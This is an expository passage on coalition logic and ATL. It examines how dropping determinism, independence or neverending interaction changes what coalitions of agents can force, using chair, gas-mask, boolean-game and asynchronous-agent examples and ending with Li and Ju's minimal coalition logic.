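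Li and Ju call an action *conditionally available* when an agent's ability to perform it depends on what other agents do in the same step. Sitting is conditionally available to agent a because a can sit only if agent b does not.

A choice set depends only on the state, so it cannot express this condition. The modeller keeps Sit in both choice sets but has to remove the pair (Sit, Sit), which leaves a gap like the one left by deleting the (Move, Move) row at the crossing.

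The gap affects what a coalition can guarantee. In a variant of the laboratory example, Adam and Bob have only one gas mask, and the damaged container may or may not leak. Whoever wears the mask survives, and anyone without one may die. Each man can guarantee his own survival by putting on the mask, but together they cannot guarantee that both survive, because only one of them can wear it. If they had two masks, they could guarantee this by each wearing one.

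So superadditivity, the law that two disjoint coalitions can together force both of the results they can force separately, fails in the one-mask laboratory. The two results are compatible, since both men live if the container holds, but the men cannot combine the two actions that would guarantee those results.

### Four models of one chair

The chair example is simple enough to model in several ways and compare the results. Suppose both agents are standing, and each can go for the chair or stay put. If neither goes, both remain standing. If only one goes, that agent sits down. Once one agent is seated, each agent has only one action, which changes nothing.

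The four models below agree on all of this. They differ only in what happens when both agents go for the chair.

- **Tie-break:** the actions are attempts, and if both agents try, a gets the chair.
- **Open outcome:** the actions are attempts, and if both agents try, either may get the chair. The joint action therefore has two possible next states.
- **Environment:** the actions are attempts, and a third agent e names a or b at every step. If both try, the one that e names gets the chair.
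- **Conditional:** the actions are sitting and standing, and the agents cannot carry out the pair (Sit, Sit).

| Model | If both go for the chair | Can a force "a is seated"? | Can b force "b is seated"? | Constraint that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-break | a sits | yes | no | none |
| Open outcome | a or b sits | no | no | determinism |
| Environment | whoever e names sits | only together with e | only together with e | none |
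| Conditional | impossible | yes | yes | independence |

In the tie-break model, agent a's attempt succeeds whatever b does, but b's succeeds only if a stays put, so b cannot force its own success. In the open-outcome model, neither agent can force success, because the other may also try and win.

In the environment model, too, neither a nor b can guarantee sitting by acting alone, since e might name the other agent. Agents a and e can together ensure that a sits, whatever b does, if a tries and e names a. Likewise, b and e can ensure that b sits. In any of the four models, a and b can also decide together which of them sits, by having one go and the other stay.

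In the conditional model, when a chooses Sit, the only compatible action for b is Stand. The only outcome is that a is seated, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X (a is seated) is true. ⟨⟨b⟩⟩X (b is seated) is true for the same reason. But the two agents together cannot force an outcome in which both are seated.

The room, the chair and the agents' bodies are the same in each case. Only the treatment of one joint action differs, and this changes which agents can be sure of a seat.

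Another possible rule is that two agents who go for the chair at once bump into each other and both remain standing. This rule is deterministic and gives neither agent an advantage. Neither can force an outcome in which it gets the chair, but each can keep the other off the chair by going for it too, which neither can do in the open-outcome model.

Li and Ju describe another possibility for the doorway, in which agent a is a little stronger than b. If both try to pass, either both fail or a gets through. Agent a therefore cannot guarantee that it will pass, but by trying, it can guarantee that b won't. Agent b cannot guarantee that a won't pass.

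### Two guarantees that cannot both be used

The conditional model makes these two formulas true at the same state:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩X (a is seated)

⟨⟨b⟩⟩X ¬(a is seated)

Agent a can force the first result by sitting, and b can force the second by sitting. Two coalitions with no common member can force contradictory results only when independence fails.

Actions can exclude one another even under determinism and neverending interaction, since the conditional chair satisfies both constraints. *The Lattice of Coalition Logics between MCL and CL* (2026) gives an abstract version of the same pattern, with one structure for every prime number. In each structure, agent a has an action that guarantees one next state and agent b has an action that guarantees a different one, but the agents cannot take these actions together. Every state has a successor and every executable joint action has one outcome, so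 independence does not follow from the other two constraints.

The contradiction arises because ATL lets the coalition choose first. When actions exclude one another, that choice removes some of the other agents' replies. When we test the ability of either a or b, that agent sits first and the other can no longer sit.

Each test gives the right answer for one order of play, since whichever agent moved first could secure the chair and the other could not. The conditional model takes a's power from one of these turn-based games and b's power from the other, although the agents in the chair example choose simultaneously.

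This changes what ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X φ means. In a standard structure, it means that a has an action that guarantees φ against everything the others could have chosen. With conditional availability, the action only has to guarantee φ against everything the others can do *alongside it*. Agent b could have chosen to sit, but a's action doesn't have to guarantee φ against that choice.

The difference matters for verification. Suppose two robots share one charging dock, and a modeller removes the joint action in which both drive onto it. A model checker will report that each robot can guarantee that it is charging after the next step. Two teams could each rely on that result and program their robots to dock in the same step. The model has no outcome for that joint action, so the check gives no warning.

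A modeller can leave out the joint action in which both agents choose Sit and use a stricter notion of ability. An action then counts towards a guarantee only if it can be combined with every action that the other agent could choose individually. Sit fails this requirement because the agents cannot both choose it. Neither a nor b can therefore force its own seat, as in the open-outcome model.

The stricter notion also rules out contradictory guarantees between the two agents. If a's action is compatible with every action available to b, it is compatible with any action b uses to guarantee something. The agents can then perform both actions together, and the outcome must satisfy both guarantees. But the stricter notion leaves out the fact that, in the room, a can sit down as long as b holds back. The weaker notion includes this fact but no longer describes what a can rely on.

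### The dispute over attempts

A defender of independence can say that the conditional model uses the wrong actions. Whether a sits depends partly on b, so a can choose only to try to sit. Both agents can try at the same moment, so every combination of actions is possible, and the narrow doorway or the single chair affects only the outcome.

In their later work on the three constraints, Li and Ju agree with Sergot that independence holds when a model contains only special kinds of action, such as attempts. But they do not accept that every case of excluded actions should be modelled this way, and had earlier given two reasons why not.

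If agents can always try their actions at the same time, every joint action is available, and the distinction between available and unavailable joint actions becomes trivial. Yet "they cannot sit at the same time" makes sense as a statement about what the two agents can do.

This reason has limited force, because a choice set of attempts can still vary from state to state. An agent who is already seated, or who is in another building, cannot try to sit on this chair. Independence requires only that attempts open to different agents at the same state can be made together, not that every attempt is open at every state.

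The attempt models also preserve a version of the sentence that Li and Ju want to keep. In all four models, this formula is true:

¬⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩X (a is seated ∧ b is seated)

The attempt models omit the claim about the *actions* of sitting, as distinct from the results. Coalition logic cannot express that difference anyway, since its formulas do not name actions. The omission matters more to someone who wants the model to record what each agent did.

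Li and Ju's other reason is that attempts fit badly with determinism. If both agents try to sit, it is natural to think that either might succeed. A deterministic model must specify who gets the seat, but the modeller may not have a fact that settles this. Choosing agent a as the winner would then guarantee the seat to that agent based only on a guess.

The more serious difficulty arises when there is no known tie-break. The modeller can then leave the outcome open, which violates determinism, or add the environment as an agent, which again raises the question of whether the environment really does anything when b loses a race for a chair.

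Li and Ju use the same doorway as a case against independence when the action is "pass" and as a case against determinism when the action is "try to pass". Which constraint the example breaks therefore depends on how the actions are described.

Modelling actions as attempts works best when something in the system resolves conflicts. For example, two processors can request the same memory cell in the same step, and a circuit can grant one request and delay the other. Either processor can then perform the action "request" at any time, and a documented rule determines the outcome. Conditional availability fits better when the modeller only wants to describe which completed actions can occur together, without explaining how the agents avoid the forbidden pair.

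### The lack of a simple repair

If a structure lacks determinism, a modeller can add an environment agent and leave every formula about the original agents unchanged. Li and Ju looked for a similar method for structures that lack independence, but reported that they "do not think of a natural way" to do it in coalition logic. They tentatively concluded that coalition logic may be able to simulate the missing constraint, but that doing so would not be trivial.

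The chair example shows why the method for determinism cannot be used here. In the conditional model, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X (a is seated) and ⟨⟨b⟩⟩X ¬(a is seated) are true together. No standard structure can make both true, however many extra agents or states it contains, because superadditivity would let a and b force a contradiction. A simulation therefore has to translate the formulas as well as the structure.

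One such translation makes the hidden order of play explicit. From the state where both agents are standing, a new scheduler agent first chooses whether a or b will go first. The agent it names then sits or stands, and the other chooses from whatever is left. The claim that a can force its seat becomes:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X (a goes first → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X (a is seated))

This is true, and so is the matching formula for b. They no longer conflict, because each concerns a different branch. Only one agent has a choice at each state, so the new structure satisfies independence and determinism.

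However, the translation replaces a simultaneous choice with a sequence of three. With more agents, it needs a separate branch for every coalition whose ability we want to test, and n agents form 2ⁿ coalitions. If the members of a coalition can block one another's actions, one agent would have to choose for all of them. The translation can reproduce the answers, but it is hard to call this a natural picture of people choosing at the same time.

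### Shared control of a variable

Choices can also conflict when agents set the values of true-or-false variables. In a *boolean game*, each player controls some variables and wants a certain formula to be true. The usual definition gives players *exclusive control*, meaning that no two players control the same variable, so their choices cannot clash. The next state consists of the values the players chose for their variables, as in Moore composition.

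*Relaxing Exclusive Control in Boolean Games* (Belardinelli, Grandi and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that exactly one agent controls each variable, so a variable can have several controllers or none. Each agent proposes values for the variables it controls, and the transition function uses a rule to combine the proposals.

A simple kind of rule uses a threshold. Variable p becomes true if more than m agents set it to true, and otherwise becomes false. With two agents, thresholds of 0 and 1 give these results:

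| Threshold | When p becomes true | Who can force p | Who can force ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least one agent sets it to true | either agent alone | only both together |
| 1 | both agents set it to true | only both together | either agent alone |

A lock that needs two keys works by the rule with threshold 1. Either keyholder can keep it shut, but opening it takes both.

These structures satisfy all three constraints. Each agent's options depend only on the current state, every agent has at least one option, and the rule gives exactly one result for every combination. Agents can disagree about p because the rule takes conflicting choices as input. The tie-break model of the chair works the same way, with a rule that favours a.

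Shared control suits cases where the rule for combining the agents' choices is part of the system. Belardinelli and colleagues give the example of a committee that votes on a single issue by majority. The decision is one variable that every member controls, and the majority rule is the transition function. If the vote is repeated, members see each result and can change their ballots in the next round.

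They also model people who influence one another's opinions on a network. Each person chooses whether to reveal their opinion, and everyone then updates their own in response to the opinions they can see. Nobody directly controls the variables that represent opinions, even their own. The transition function updates those variables based on what people have revealed.

The modeller can't look up a rule of this kind for the chair or the doorway. They can write one, but it would be an assumption about who wins.

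### From shared to exclusive control

Belardinelli and colleagues prove that a model checker designed for exclusive control can also handle shared control. They add a dummy agent, written ∗, and a variable called turn. Each original agent receives a private copy of every variable it controls. One step of the original structure then becomes two:

1. While turn is false, each agent records its choices in its private copies, and ∗ sets turn to true.
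2. While turn is true, ∗ reads the copies, applies the rule and sets the real variables. The other agents can only reset their copies to false, and turn becomes false again.

Only ∗ now controls the real variables, and only one agent controls each copy, so control is exclusive. To match the extra step, the translation replaces every X in a formula with XX. The original formula is true at a state exactly when the translated one is true at the matching state in which turn and all the copies are false.

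Suppose agent 1 controls p, agent 2 controls both p and q, and p becomes true if at least one of them sets it to true. Initially, p is true and q is false. Agent 1 sets p to true, while agent 2 sets p to false and q to true. In the original structure, both variables are true in the next state. The new structure has an intermediate state where agent 1's copy of p and agent 2's copy of q are true. From these copies, ∗ determines that p and q should both be true.

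This dummy agent, ∗, has exactly one action at every state, because the rule determines what it must do. Adding ∗ to a coalition therefore gives the coalition no more power, and the analysis doesn't have to assume that ∗ is hostile or friendly. The environment agent e in the chair example, by contrast, has a real choice, so a gains power by joining with it.

The new structure and formula are only polynomially larger than the originals. Belardinelli and colleagues use this to show that ATL model checking with memoryless strategies has the same complexity under shared control as under exclusive control. Both problems are complete for Δ₃ᴾ, one level above Δ₂ᴾ.

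The problem of testing whether a formula is true in *some* structure may be undecidable. Belardinelli and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Jelle Gerbrandy showing that, for a one-step logic with shared control, the problem is decidable with one or two agents and undecidable with three or more. They note that this result does not immediately transfer to their own structures, because Gerbrandy's language has different operators.

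The reduction also depends on perfect information, because ∗ must read every agent's private copies before applying the rule. Belardinelli and colleagues leave open whether the reduction still works when agents can observe only the variables they control.

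## Interaction that never ends

Neverending interaction requires every state to have at least one executable joint action. Determinism and independence don't guarantee this. Both hold trivially at a state where no agent has an action, because there are no joint actions for them to constrain, so a structure can satisfy both and still come to a stop.

The requirement comes from the verification of *reactive systems*, such as operating systems and traffic controllers, which must keep responding to their surroundings. They produce no final result, so engineers judge them by their behaviour over time. Alur and colleagues recount that in 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed specifying these systems in a temporal logic whose formulas describe infinite sequences of states. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli add that infinite paths suit a system that must always be ready for another input.

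Under this constraint, every *maximal* path (one that cannot be extended) is infinite. A finite path ends in a state that has a successor, so the path can be extended.

Every agent also has at least one action at every state. But even without this constraint, one agent cannot drop out while the others go on. For example, in Li and Ju's model of the laboratory with one gas mask, neither man has an action once one of them has died. To let the survivor act, the modeller would have to give the dead man an action too.

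Modellers often keep the constraint even when the real process ends. For example, Kurpiewski and colleagues require every state to have a successor and every play to be infinite, although the rocket they model spends only about five minutes in space.

### What is true at a terminal state

A *terminal state* is one where the agents cannot carry out any joint action. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ requires the coalition A to have an available joint action, so at a terminal state it is false for every A and every φ, even a tautology (⊤). It is false even for the empty coalition, whose single "joint action" of choosing nothing counts as available only if some state can come next. Coalition logic excludes terminal states with the axiom ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⊤.

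Conversely, every claim that a coalition A cannot prevent φ in the next state is true at a terminal state, even when φ is a contradiction. ATL writes this claim as AX φ, an abbreviation of ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ¬φ. A model checker could therefore report that nobody can prevent a crash in the next step, even though there is no next step.

Terminal states also break the law that the grand coalition can force whatever is possible:

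¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬φ → ⟨⟨AG⟩⟩X φ

At a terminal state, the left side is true and the right side is false, even if every executable joint action in the structure has only one outcome. The law therefore depends on interaction never ending as well as on determinism. Li and Ju avoid part of the problem by defining "φ is possible next" as ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ⊤ ∧ ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬φ, which requires a next state to exist.

The definition of a strategy also fails for goals that take many steps. A strategy must give an available action after *every* finite sequence of states. If an agent has no action at one state, no rule can do this, so the agent has no strategies at all, even for plays that never reach that state. A modeller could limit the requirement to sequences that can continue, but would then have to decide what "always" and "next" mean on a path that stops.

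### Doing nothing forever

The usual fix is to give every agent only one action at a terminal state, "do nothing", which leads back to the same state. The crossing example already does this at the states "both" and "crash".

Li and Ju discuss the repair with rock-paper-scissors, which ends when someone wins. The structure has three states: undecided, player 1 has won, and player 2 has won. While the game is undecided, the players have nine joint actions. Three are ties, which leave the game undecided, and each player wins in three of the others. In the two states where someone has won, each player can only do nothing. The repair adds one transition to each of these states, so the structure has 11 transitions in total.

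These formulas have different truth values at "player 1 has won" before and after the repair:

| Formula | Terminal state | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X ⊤ | false | true |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X (player 1 has won) | false | true |
| 1X (player 2 has won) | true | false |

The answers with the loop are more natural. Li and Ju see no apparent problem with the repair, although they note that the game's time intuitively doesn't end in the repaired model.

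To recover the original answers, they add a proposition tm, which marks terminal states, and require that a state where tm is true have only itself as a successor. A modeller can turn any structure with terminal states into one without them this way. The old claim that A can force φ next then becomes

¬tm ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ.

The marker also creates a new law:

(φ ∧ tm) → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ

If φ is true at a state marked tm, every coalition can force φ in the next state, because the next state is the same state. Li and Ju conclude that the result is a new logic, unlike the one they get by adding an environment agent.

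The loop, which extends a finite play by repeating the last state forever, can change the value of a temporal formula only if the formula uses "next". The operators "always", "eventually" and "until" are unaffected because the repeated states contain nothing new. GF φ (φ is true again and again) and FG φ (from some point on, φ is always true) also have the same value on the finite play and on its extension. Both are true exactly when φ is true in the last state.

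Quantities that accumulate over time are more sensitive. Suppose a modeller attaches a number to each state and measures a strategy by the long-run average of these numbers, as Najib does for the warehouse robots. If the play reaches a state with a loop, that state's number determines the average, and what the agents did before has no effect on it.

### Paths that end

Another option is to let paths be finite. *Alternating-time Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) interprets ATL over such paths, which it calls "traces". The modeller marks some states as *final*, and the temporal formulas describe finite paths that end in a final state. In the version that Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli use, every joint action in every state still leads to a next state, so the structure satisfies all three constraints and only the choice of paths changes.

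On a finite path, X φ is true at a position only if there is a next position and φ is true there, so X φ and X ¬φ are both false at the last position. The formula ¬X ⊤ is true exactly at the last position, so the language needs no extra marker like tm. Because the path may end at a final state, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is false there for every coalition, as it was at a terminal state.

This reading causes a problem when the agents can postpone the end. Only paths that reach a final state count, so endless ties in rock-paper-scissors are ignored and "someone eventually wins" is true on every path. But if both players always choose rock, their strategies produce no finite paths, so together they can "force" even a contradiction, as the two vehicles could without independence. A modeller can prevent this by limiting the number of steps, as Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli do in their tests.

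Their tool, ATL\*AS, can check ATL\* over finite paths as well as infinite ones. For finite paths, it works as follows:

1. It translates the temporal goal into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a path state by state and accepts it if the goal has been met.
2. It combines the automaton with the game structure, so that each combined state records both the state of the system and the progress towards the goal.
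3. It removes the combined states in which the system is final but the automaton does not accept.
4. It repeatedly removes states from which the coalition cannot be sure of staying among those that remain.

For infinite paths, the tool must use a more complicated automaton and solve a *parity game*, in which the winner depends on which states recur forever. Checking finite paths has the same worst-case complexity as checking infinite ones, but in practice it was often faster by several orders of magnitude, largely because the automata were much smaller.

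The tests on finite paths used a counter that the agents could try to raise to its maximum. One version of the tool listed every state, while a *symbolic* version represented whole sets of states by compact diagrams. The first took over 27 hours on a model with nearly 500,000 states, while the second took less than an hour and a half on one with more than three million. Formula length limited the tool more than model size did. With about 1,000 states and a chain of n successive goals, running time grew linearly up to n = 11 and exponentially after that. At n = 19, every program the tool uses to build automata ran out of resources.

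On infinite paths, the tool took 21 seconds for six processes competing for a shared resource, while an existing checker for a more expressive logic took almost 17 hours. With only two processes, the existing checker was faster.

Their main application shows why an analyst might prefer finite paths. Over a fixed number of steps, an attacker tries to take over five servers while two defenders share a budget for monitoring and repairing them. The analysts wanted the smallest budget that would let the defenders guarantee that no server was still compromised after ten steps. They expressed "still compromised" with FG, which on a finite path refers to the last state.

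The budget needed depended on how the defenders turned warning signs into suspicion, which determined the actions they could take. A rule that scaled suspicion to the evidence required a budget of 10. One that assumed the worst as soon as a critical sign appeared required 12, and two other rules required 14. These restrictions on actions represented the defenders' limited view of the network. Modelling that view directly would have made the problem undecidable.

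Finite paths don't remove that difficulty in general. In *Imperfect Information in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019) proved that the complexity results for infinite paths carry over to finite ones. They also found that the problem becomes decidable when all actions are public.

Other researchers keep infinite plays but require agents to reach their goals in finite time. In *Nash Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Concurrent Games*, Rajasekaran and Vardi (2021) give each agent a goal that some finite beginning of the play must meet. They ask whether the agents have strategies that satisfy the goals of exactly the agents in a chosen set W and leave no agent outside W able to reach its goal by changing only its own strategy. This problem is PSPACE-complete. *Alternating-time temporal logic ATL with finitely bounded semantics*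 requires players to set a time limit when they claim that something will eventually happen. This differs from standard ATL in a game where an opponent names any whole number and the system counts down from it. The countdown always ends, but no limit set in advance is long enough for every number.

### Agents that never get a turn

An interaction can also go on forever without one of the agents ever affecting it. In a turn-based asynchronous structure, the scheduler picks which agent moves, and the three constraints allow it to pick the same one every time. The others still have actions at every state, but those actions never have any effect.

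To exclude such plays, the modeller adds one fairness constraint per agent, which requires the scheduler to pick that agent infinitely often. Weak and strong constraints differ only for options that repeatedly become available and unavailable. Here the scheduler can pick any agent at any time, so the two are equivalent.

Alur and colleagues illustrate both kinds with a protocol for sending messages over an unreliable channel. The sender tags a message with 0 and waits for an acknowledgment with the same tag. If it receives one, it sends a message tagged 1. If it receives the wrong acknowledgment, it resends the message. Weak constraints on the scheduler ensure that the sender and the environment both keep getting turns, but the environment could still use every turn to deliver a wrong acknowledgment. Its chance to deliver the right one disappears each time the sender resends, so Alur and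 colleagues add a strong constraint to exclude endless errors.

Fairness constraints assume that interaction never ends. Alur and colleagues point out that any finite beginning of a play can be continued fairly, so a scheduler that has ignored an agent for a million steps has not yet broken the constraint. If plays were finite, such a constraint would exclude nothing, and a modeller would have to limit how long an agent can wait.

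The constraints also change what counts as a strategy. When a model checker tests what coalition A can do, the protagonist must obey the constraints on A's members, and the antagonist must obey those on the other agents. With a fair scheduler, the time bound for ATL model checking rises from m × ℓ to n × m × k² × ℓ, where n is the number of states and k the number of agents. With strong constraints, the bound grows exponentially in the number of constraints.

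### Choices that do not match

Asynchronous agents can get stuck even though every state has a successor. Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk (2020), in *Strategic Abilities of Asynchronous Agents*, found this problem in a framework that two of them had helped to develop. In this framework, each agent has its own local states and a set of events it can take part in. A private event needs only one agent, while a shared event happens only if all the agents involved choose it. No global clock makes all the agents act at once.

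One example is a conference during an epidemic. The steering chair either gives up the conference or opens it by telling the general chair to proceed. The general chair and the organising chair then have to choose together whether to meet on site or online. Suppose the general chair always chooses "on site" and the organising chair always chooses "online". If the conference opens, neither event can happen and the system stops.

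The original framework covered only infinite paths, so it excluded this finite one. The only infinite path left was the one where the steering chair gives up. Model checking would therefore give the false result that the general and organising chairs can prevent the conference from opening, when they can only jam it afterwards.

Independence fails here because two of the four combinations of formats have no outcome, even though each chair can choose either format. The state after the opening does have successors, because the two chairs could agree.

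In the voting example, every joint strategy gets stuck. A voter picks candidate a or b and then presses "send", and a voting machine has to take part in each event. The machine stays in the same local state until the vote is sent, and a memoryless strategy gives it only one event in that state. If that event is a vote, the machine never accepts "send", and if it is "send", the machine never accepts a vote. The framework required at least one infinite outcome, and no joint strategy has one, so the voter and the machine could not force even a tautology. Dropping that requirement would be no better, because any strategy would then force a contradiction.

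A less detailed model can hide this kind of deadlock. *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems with Petri nets* (2025) compares models where agents perform a shared action in a single step to models where they coordinate through shared data. In the shared-data models, which are more detailed, one agent can start one joint action while its partner starts another, and both then wait forever. This deadlock does not appear in the single-step models.

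### Silent transitions

To repair their framework, Jamroga and colleagues add *silent transitions*, written ε. Each state where some combination of the agents' choices makes every event impossible gets a loop back to itself, which the system follows only when the agents choose such a combination. The conference needs one loop, at the state just after the opening. The two chairs' strategy now has two infinite paths, and on one of them the conference opens and then stays stuck, so the claim that the chairs can prevent the opening is now false, as it should be.

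They considered including finite paths instead, but decided against it because strategic operators have a rather nonstandard meaning on such paths and existing verification tools are designed for infinite ones.

The repair makes it much harder for a coalition to reach a goal, because opponents may now choose events that block the system, and in most systems they can do so early on. Coalitions can then usually guarantee only that something bad never happens. Jamroga and colleagues therefore offer an optional assumption called *opponent-reactiveness*, which requires opponents to let the system proceed whenever they can.

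Under this assumption, the steering and general chairs can bring about an on-site meeting, because the organising chair has to go along. But the organising chair can also guarantee that there is no on-site meeting, because the others have to react when its ability is tested. Two coalitions with no members in common thus have contradictory guarantees, as with the single chair in a room. Jamroga and colleagues call the contradiction superficial, because the two claims assume that different agents give way, but an engineer who relied on both claims would still be wrong.

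The fairness condition also had to be corrected. After the format is settled, the general chair can rest forever while the organising chair never gets to finish the work and close the conference. The original condition excluded this path by forbidding the system to ignore an agent whose event remained possible. But it counted an event as possible if *some* choices would allow it, even when the coalition's strategy ruled it out. It therefore also excluded every deadlock, which brought back the original error. The corrected condition counts an event as possible only if the strategy allows it.

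Even with silent transitions, the voting machine still cannot accept both a vote and "send". It can also refuse votes for *b* by choosing to accept only votes for *a*, although it is supposed to register whatever the voter chooses. Jamroga and colleagues therefore let an agent choose a *set* of events, and the other agents determine which of them happens. The machine gets a single choice that contains both votes and "send", while the voter still picks one event at a time. The voter and the machine can then together get a vote for *a* recorded, but the machine cannot do this alone.

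*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) builds the loops into each agent. An agent reads the other agents' variables as inputs, and if an input allows no other move, the agent stays in its current state. For example, a train waiting at a tunnel loops until the signal is for that train. The paper also removes "next" from the language, because agents with only local clocks have no common next step.

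## What remains when the constraints are dropped

A modeller can often restore a missing constraint by adding an environment agent, putting a loop on a terminal state or replacing actions with attempts. Li and Ju instead drop all three constraints and ask which laws about coalitions still hold.

### General concurrent game models

A *general concurrent game model* has states, agents, actions and a labeling. For each state w and each joint action δ of all the agents, it has a set R_δ(w) of possible next states. This set can contain one state, several or none. Two definitions then specify what each coalition can do.

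- **Outcomes:** suppose σ gives each member of coalition A an action. A *completion* of σ is a joint action of all the agents in which the members of A act as in σ. The outcomes of σ at w, written out_A(w, σ), are the union of the sets R_δ(w) over all completions δ.
- **Availability:** σ is available to A at w exactly when out_A(w, σ) is not empty.

A completion that the agents cannot carry out has no next states, so it adds nothing to the union. Every joint action of all the agents is a completion for the empty coalition, so the empty coalition's outcomes are all the possible next states.

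Li and Ju think that neither definition could easily be weaker. The first reflects the idea that the future depends on what all the agents do, and an available action with no outcome would be hard to make sense of.

In the standard model, a joint action σ available to A is compatible with every joint action available to the other agents. Without independence, σ is only guaranteed to be compatible with at least one of them. This guarantee holds because σ has an outcome, so the agents can carry out some completion of it.

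The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ keeps its definition, so A's action only has to guarantee φ against the compatible replies.

### One gas mask or two

The laboratory example shows the effect of dropping the constraints. In the first version, there are two gas masks and the damaged container is certain to leak:

| | Bob does nothing | Bob puts on a mask |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam does nothing** | both die | only Bob survives |
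| **Adam puts on a mask** | only Adam survives | both survive |

All three constraints hold. Each cell contains one result, so the structure is deterministic. No cell is empty, so the men's choices are independent. Afterwards each man can only do nothing, which leads back to the same state, so the interaction never ends.

In the second version, there is one mask and the container may or may not leak:

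| Adam | Bob | If the container holds | If it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | does nothing | both alive, no mask in use | both dead |
| puts on the mask | does nothing | both alive, Adam masked | only Adam alive |
| does nothing | puts on the mask | both alive, Bob masked | only Bob alive |
| puts on the mask | puts on the mask | impossible | impossible |

Now all three constraints fail:

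- **Determinism** fails in each of the first three rows, because each has two possible next states.
- **Independence** fails in the last row, since there is only one mask.
- **Neverending interaction** fails because the three states in the last column, where at least one man has died, have no successor.

Under the definitions, if Adam puts on the mask, the only completion the men can carry out is the one where Bob does nothing. This leaves two outcomes, and Adam is alive in both, so he can force his own survival. If Adam does nothing, Bob has two possible actions with two outcomes each, for a total of four. The empty coalition's outcomes are all six states in the table.

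With two masks and a certain leak, the men can together choose any of the four results. With one mask and an uncertain leak, they cannot force any one of the six results, because each joint action they can carry out has two possible outcomes. They can still force weaker results, such as Adam's survival.

### Minimal coalition logic

Li and Ju call the logic of general concurrent game models *minimal coalition logic*, or MCL. Besides the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic, it has three axioms:

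- **Liveness:** ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⊥. No coalition can force a contradiction.
- **Monotonicity of goals:** ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X (φ → ψ) → (⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ψ). If φ is certain to bring ψ with it in the next state, a coalition that can force φ can force ψ.
- **Monotonicity of coalitions:** ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ → ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X φ, whenever A is part of B. A larger coalition can force whatever a smaller one can.

It also has two rules of inference. *Modus ponens* derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. *Conditional necessitation* derives ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ψ → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X φ from any theorem φ. If coalition A can force ψ, there is a next state, and every theorem is true there. The rule needs the antecedent ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ψ because ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X φ is false at a terminal state, even when φ is a theorem.

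It may seem surprising that larger coalitions keep the powers of smaller ones even when actions can exclude one another. The reason is as follows:

1. Suppose A has an available joint action σ that guarantees φ, and A is part of B.
2. Since σ is available, the agents can carry out at least one completion δ of it.
3. Let B do its part in δ. This joint action is available to B and includes σ.
4. Every outcome of B's joint action is also an outcome of σ, so φ is true in all of them.

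In the second laboratory, Adam's guarantee still holds when Bob joins him. The two men can ensure Adam's survival by having Adam wear the mask while Bob does nothing.

Li and Ju consider the objection that too many cooks spoil the broth, and reply that the proverb concerns a different notion of ability. In their sense, a group has an ability if it has a suitable joint action, even if its members would coordinate badly in practice.

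A weak form of superadditivity also survives:

(⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ψ) → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X (φ ∧ ψ)

If φ is true in every possible next state and a coalition A can force ψ, then A can force φ and ψ together. This doesn't require two groups of agents to combine their choices, because the empty coalition, which forces φ, has nothing to choose.

### The three missing axioms

Adding three axioms to MCL gives full coalition logic:

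- **Neverending interaction:** ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⊤
- **Independence:** (⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X ψ) → ⟨⟨A ∪ B⟩⟩X (φ ∧ ψ), for coalitions with no common member
- **Determinism:** ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X (φ ∨ ψ) → (⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ ∨ ⟨⟨AG⟩⟩X ψ)

Both fail in the example of the laboratory with one mask. The first is false once someone has died. The second is false at the start, because each man can ensure his own survival but the two together cannot ensure that both survive.

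For the third, let φ be "both are alive" and ψ be "only Adam is alive". By putting on the mask, Adam guarantees that φ or ψ will be true. But he cannot force φ, because the container may leak, and the two men together cannot force ψ, because it may not leak.

Pauly's original axioms for coalition logic used a different law for determinism, ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬φ → ⟨⟨AG⟩⟩X φ, which fails at terminal states even in deterministic models. Li and Ju's axiom holds trivially at terminal states because its "if" part is false there.

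Over MCL, Pauly's law is in fact equivalent to Li and Ju's axioms for determinism and neverending interaction taken together. To derive Pauly's law, take the determinism axiom with the empty coalition as A, and use ¬φ and φ as the two alternatives:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X (¬φ ∨ φ) → (⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬φ ∨ ⟨⟨AG⟩⟩X φ)

If interaction never ends, the left side is true, so at least one of the alternatives on the right must be true. Therefore, if the empty coalition cannot force ¬φ, the grand coalition can force φ.

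In the other direction, substituting ⊤ for φ in Pauly's law turns the left side into ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ⊥. This is true by liveness, so the grand coalition can force ⊤ and a next state exists. The determinism axiom also follows. If the grand coalition cannot force ψ, Pauly's law implies that ψ is false in every possible next state, so a coalition that can force "φ or ψ" can force φ.

A logic that drops only neverending interaction therefore cannot keep Pauly's axiom, because the axiom would bring that constraint back.

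### The eight classes

A modeller can keep or drop each of the three constraints separately, which gives 2³ = 8 classes of models. We can construct an example of each class from the laboratory by varying the number of masks, whether the leak is certain, and whether the agents can still "do nothing" after a death.

| Constraints that hold | Masks | Leak | After a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | one | uncertain | no next state |
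| neverending interaction | one | uncertain | loop |
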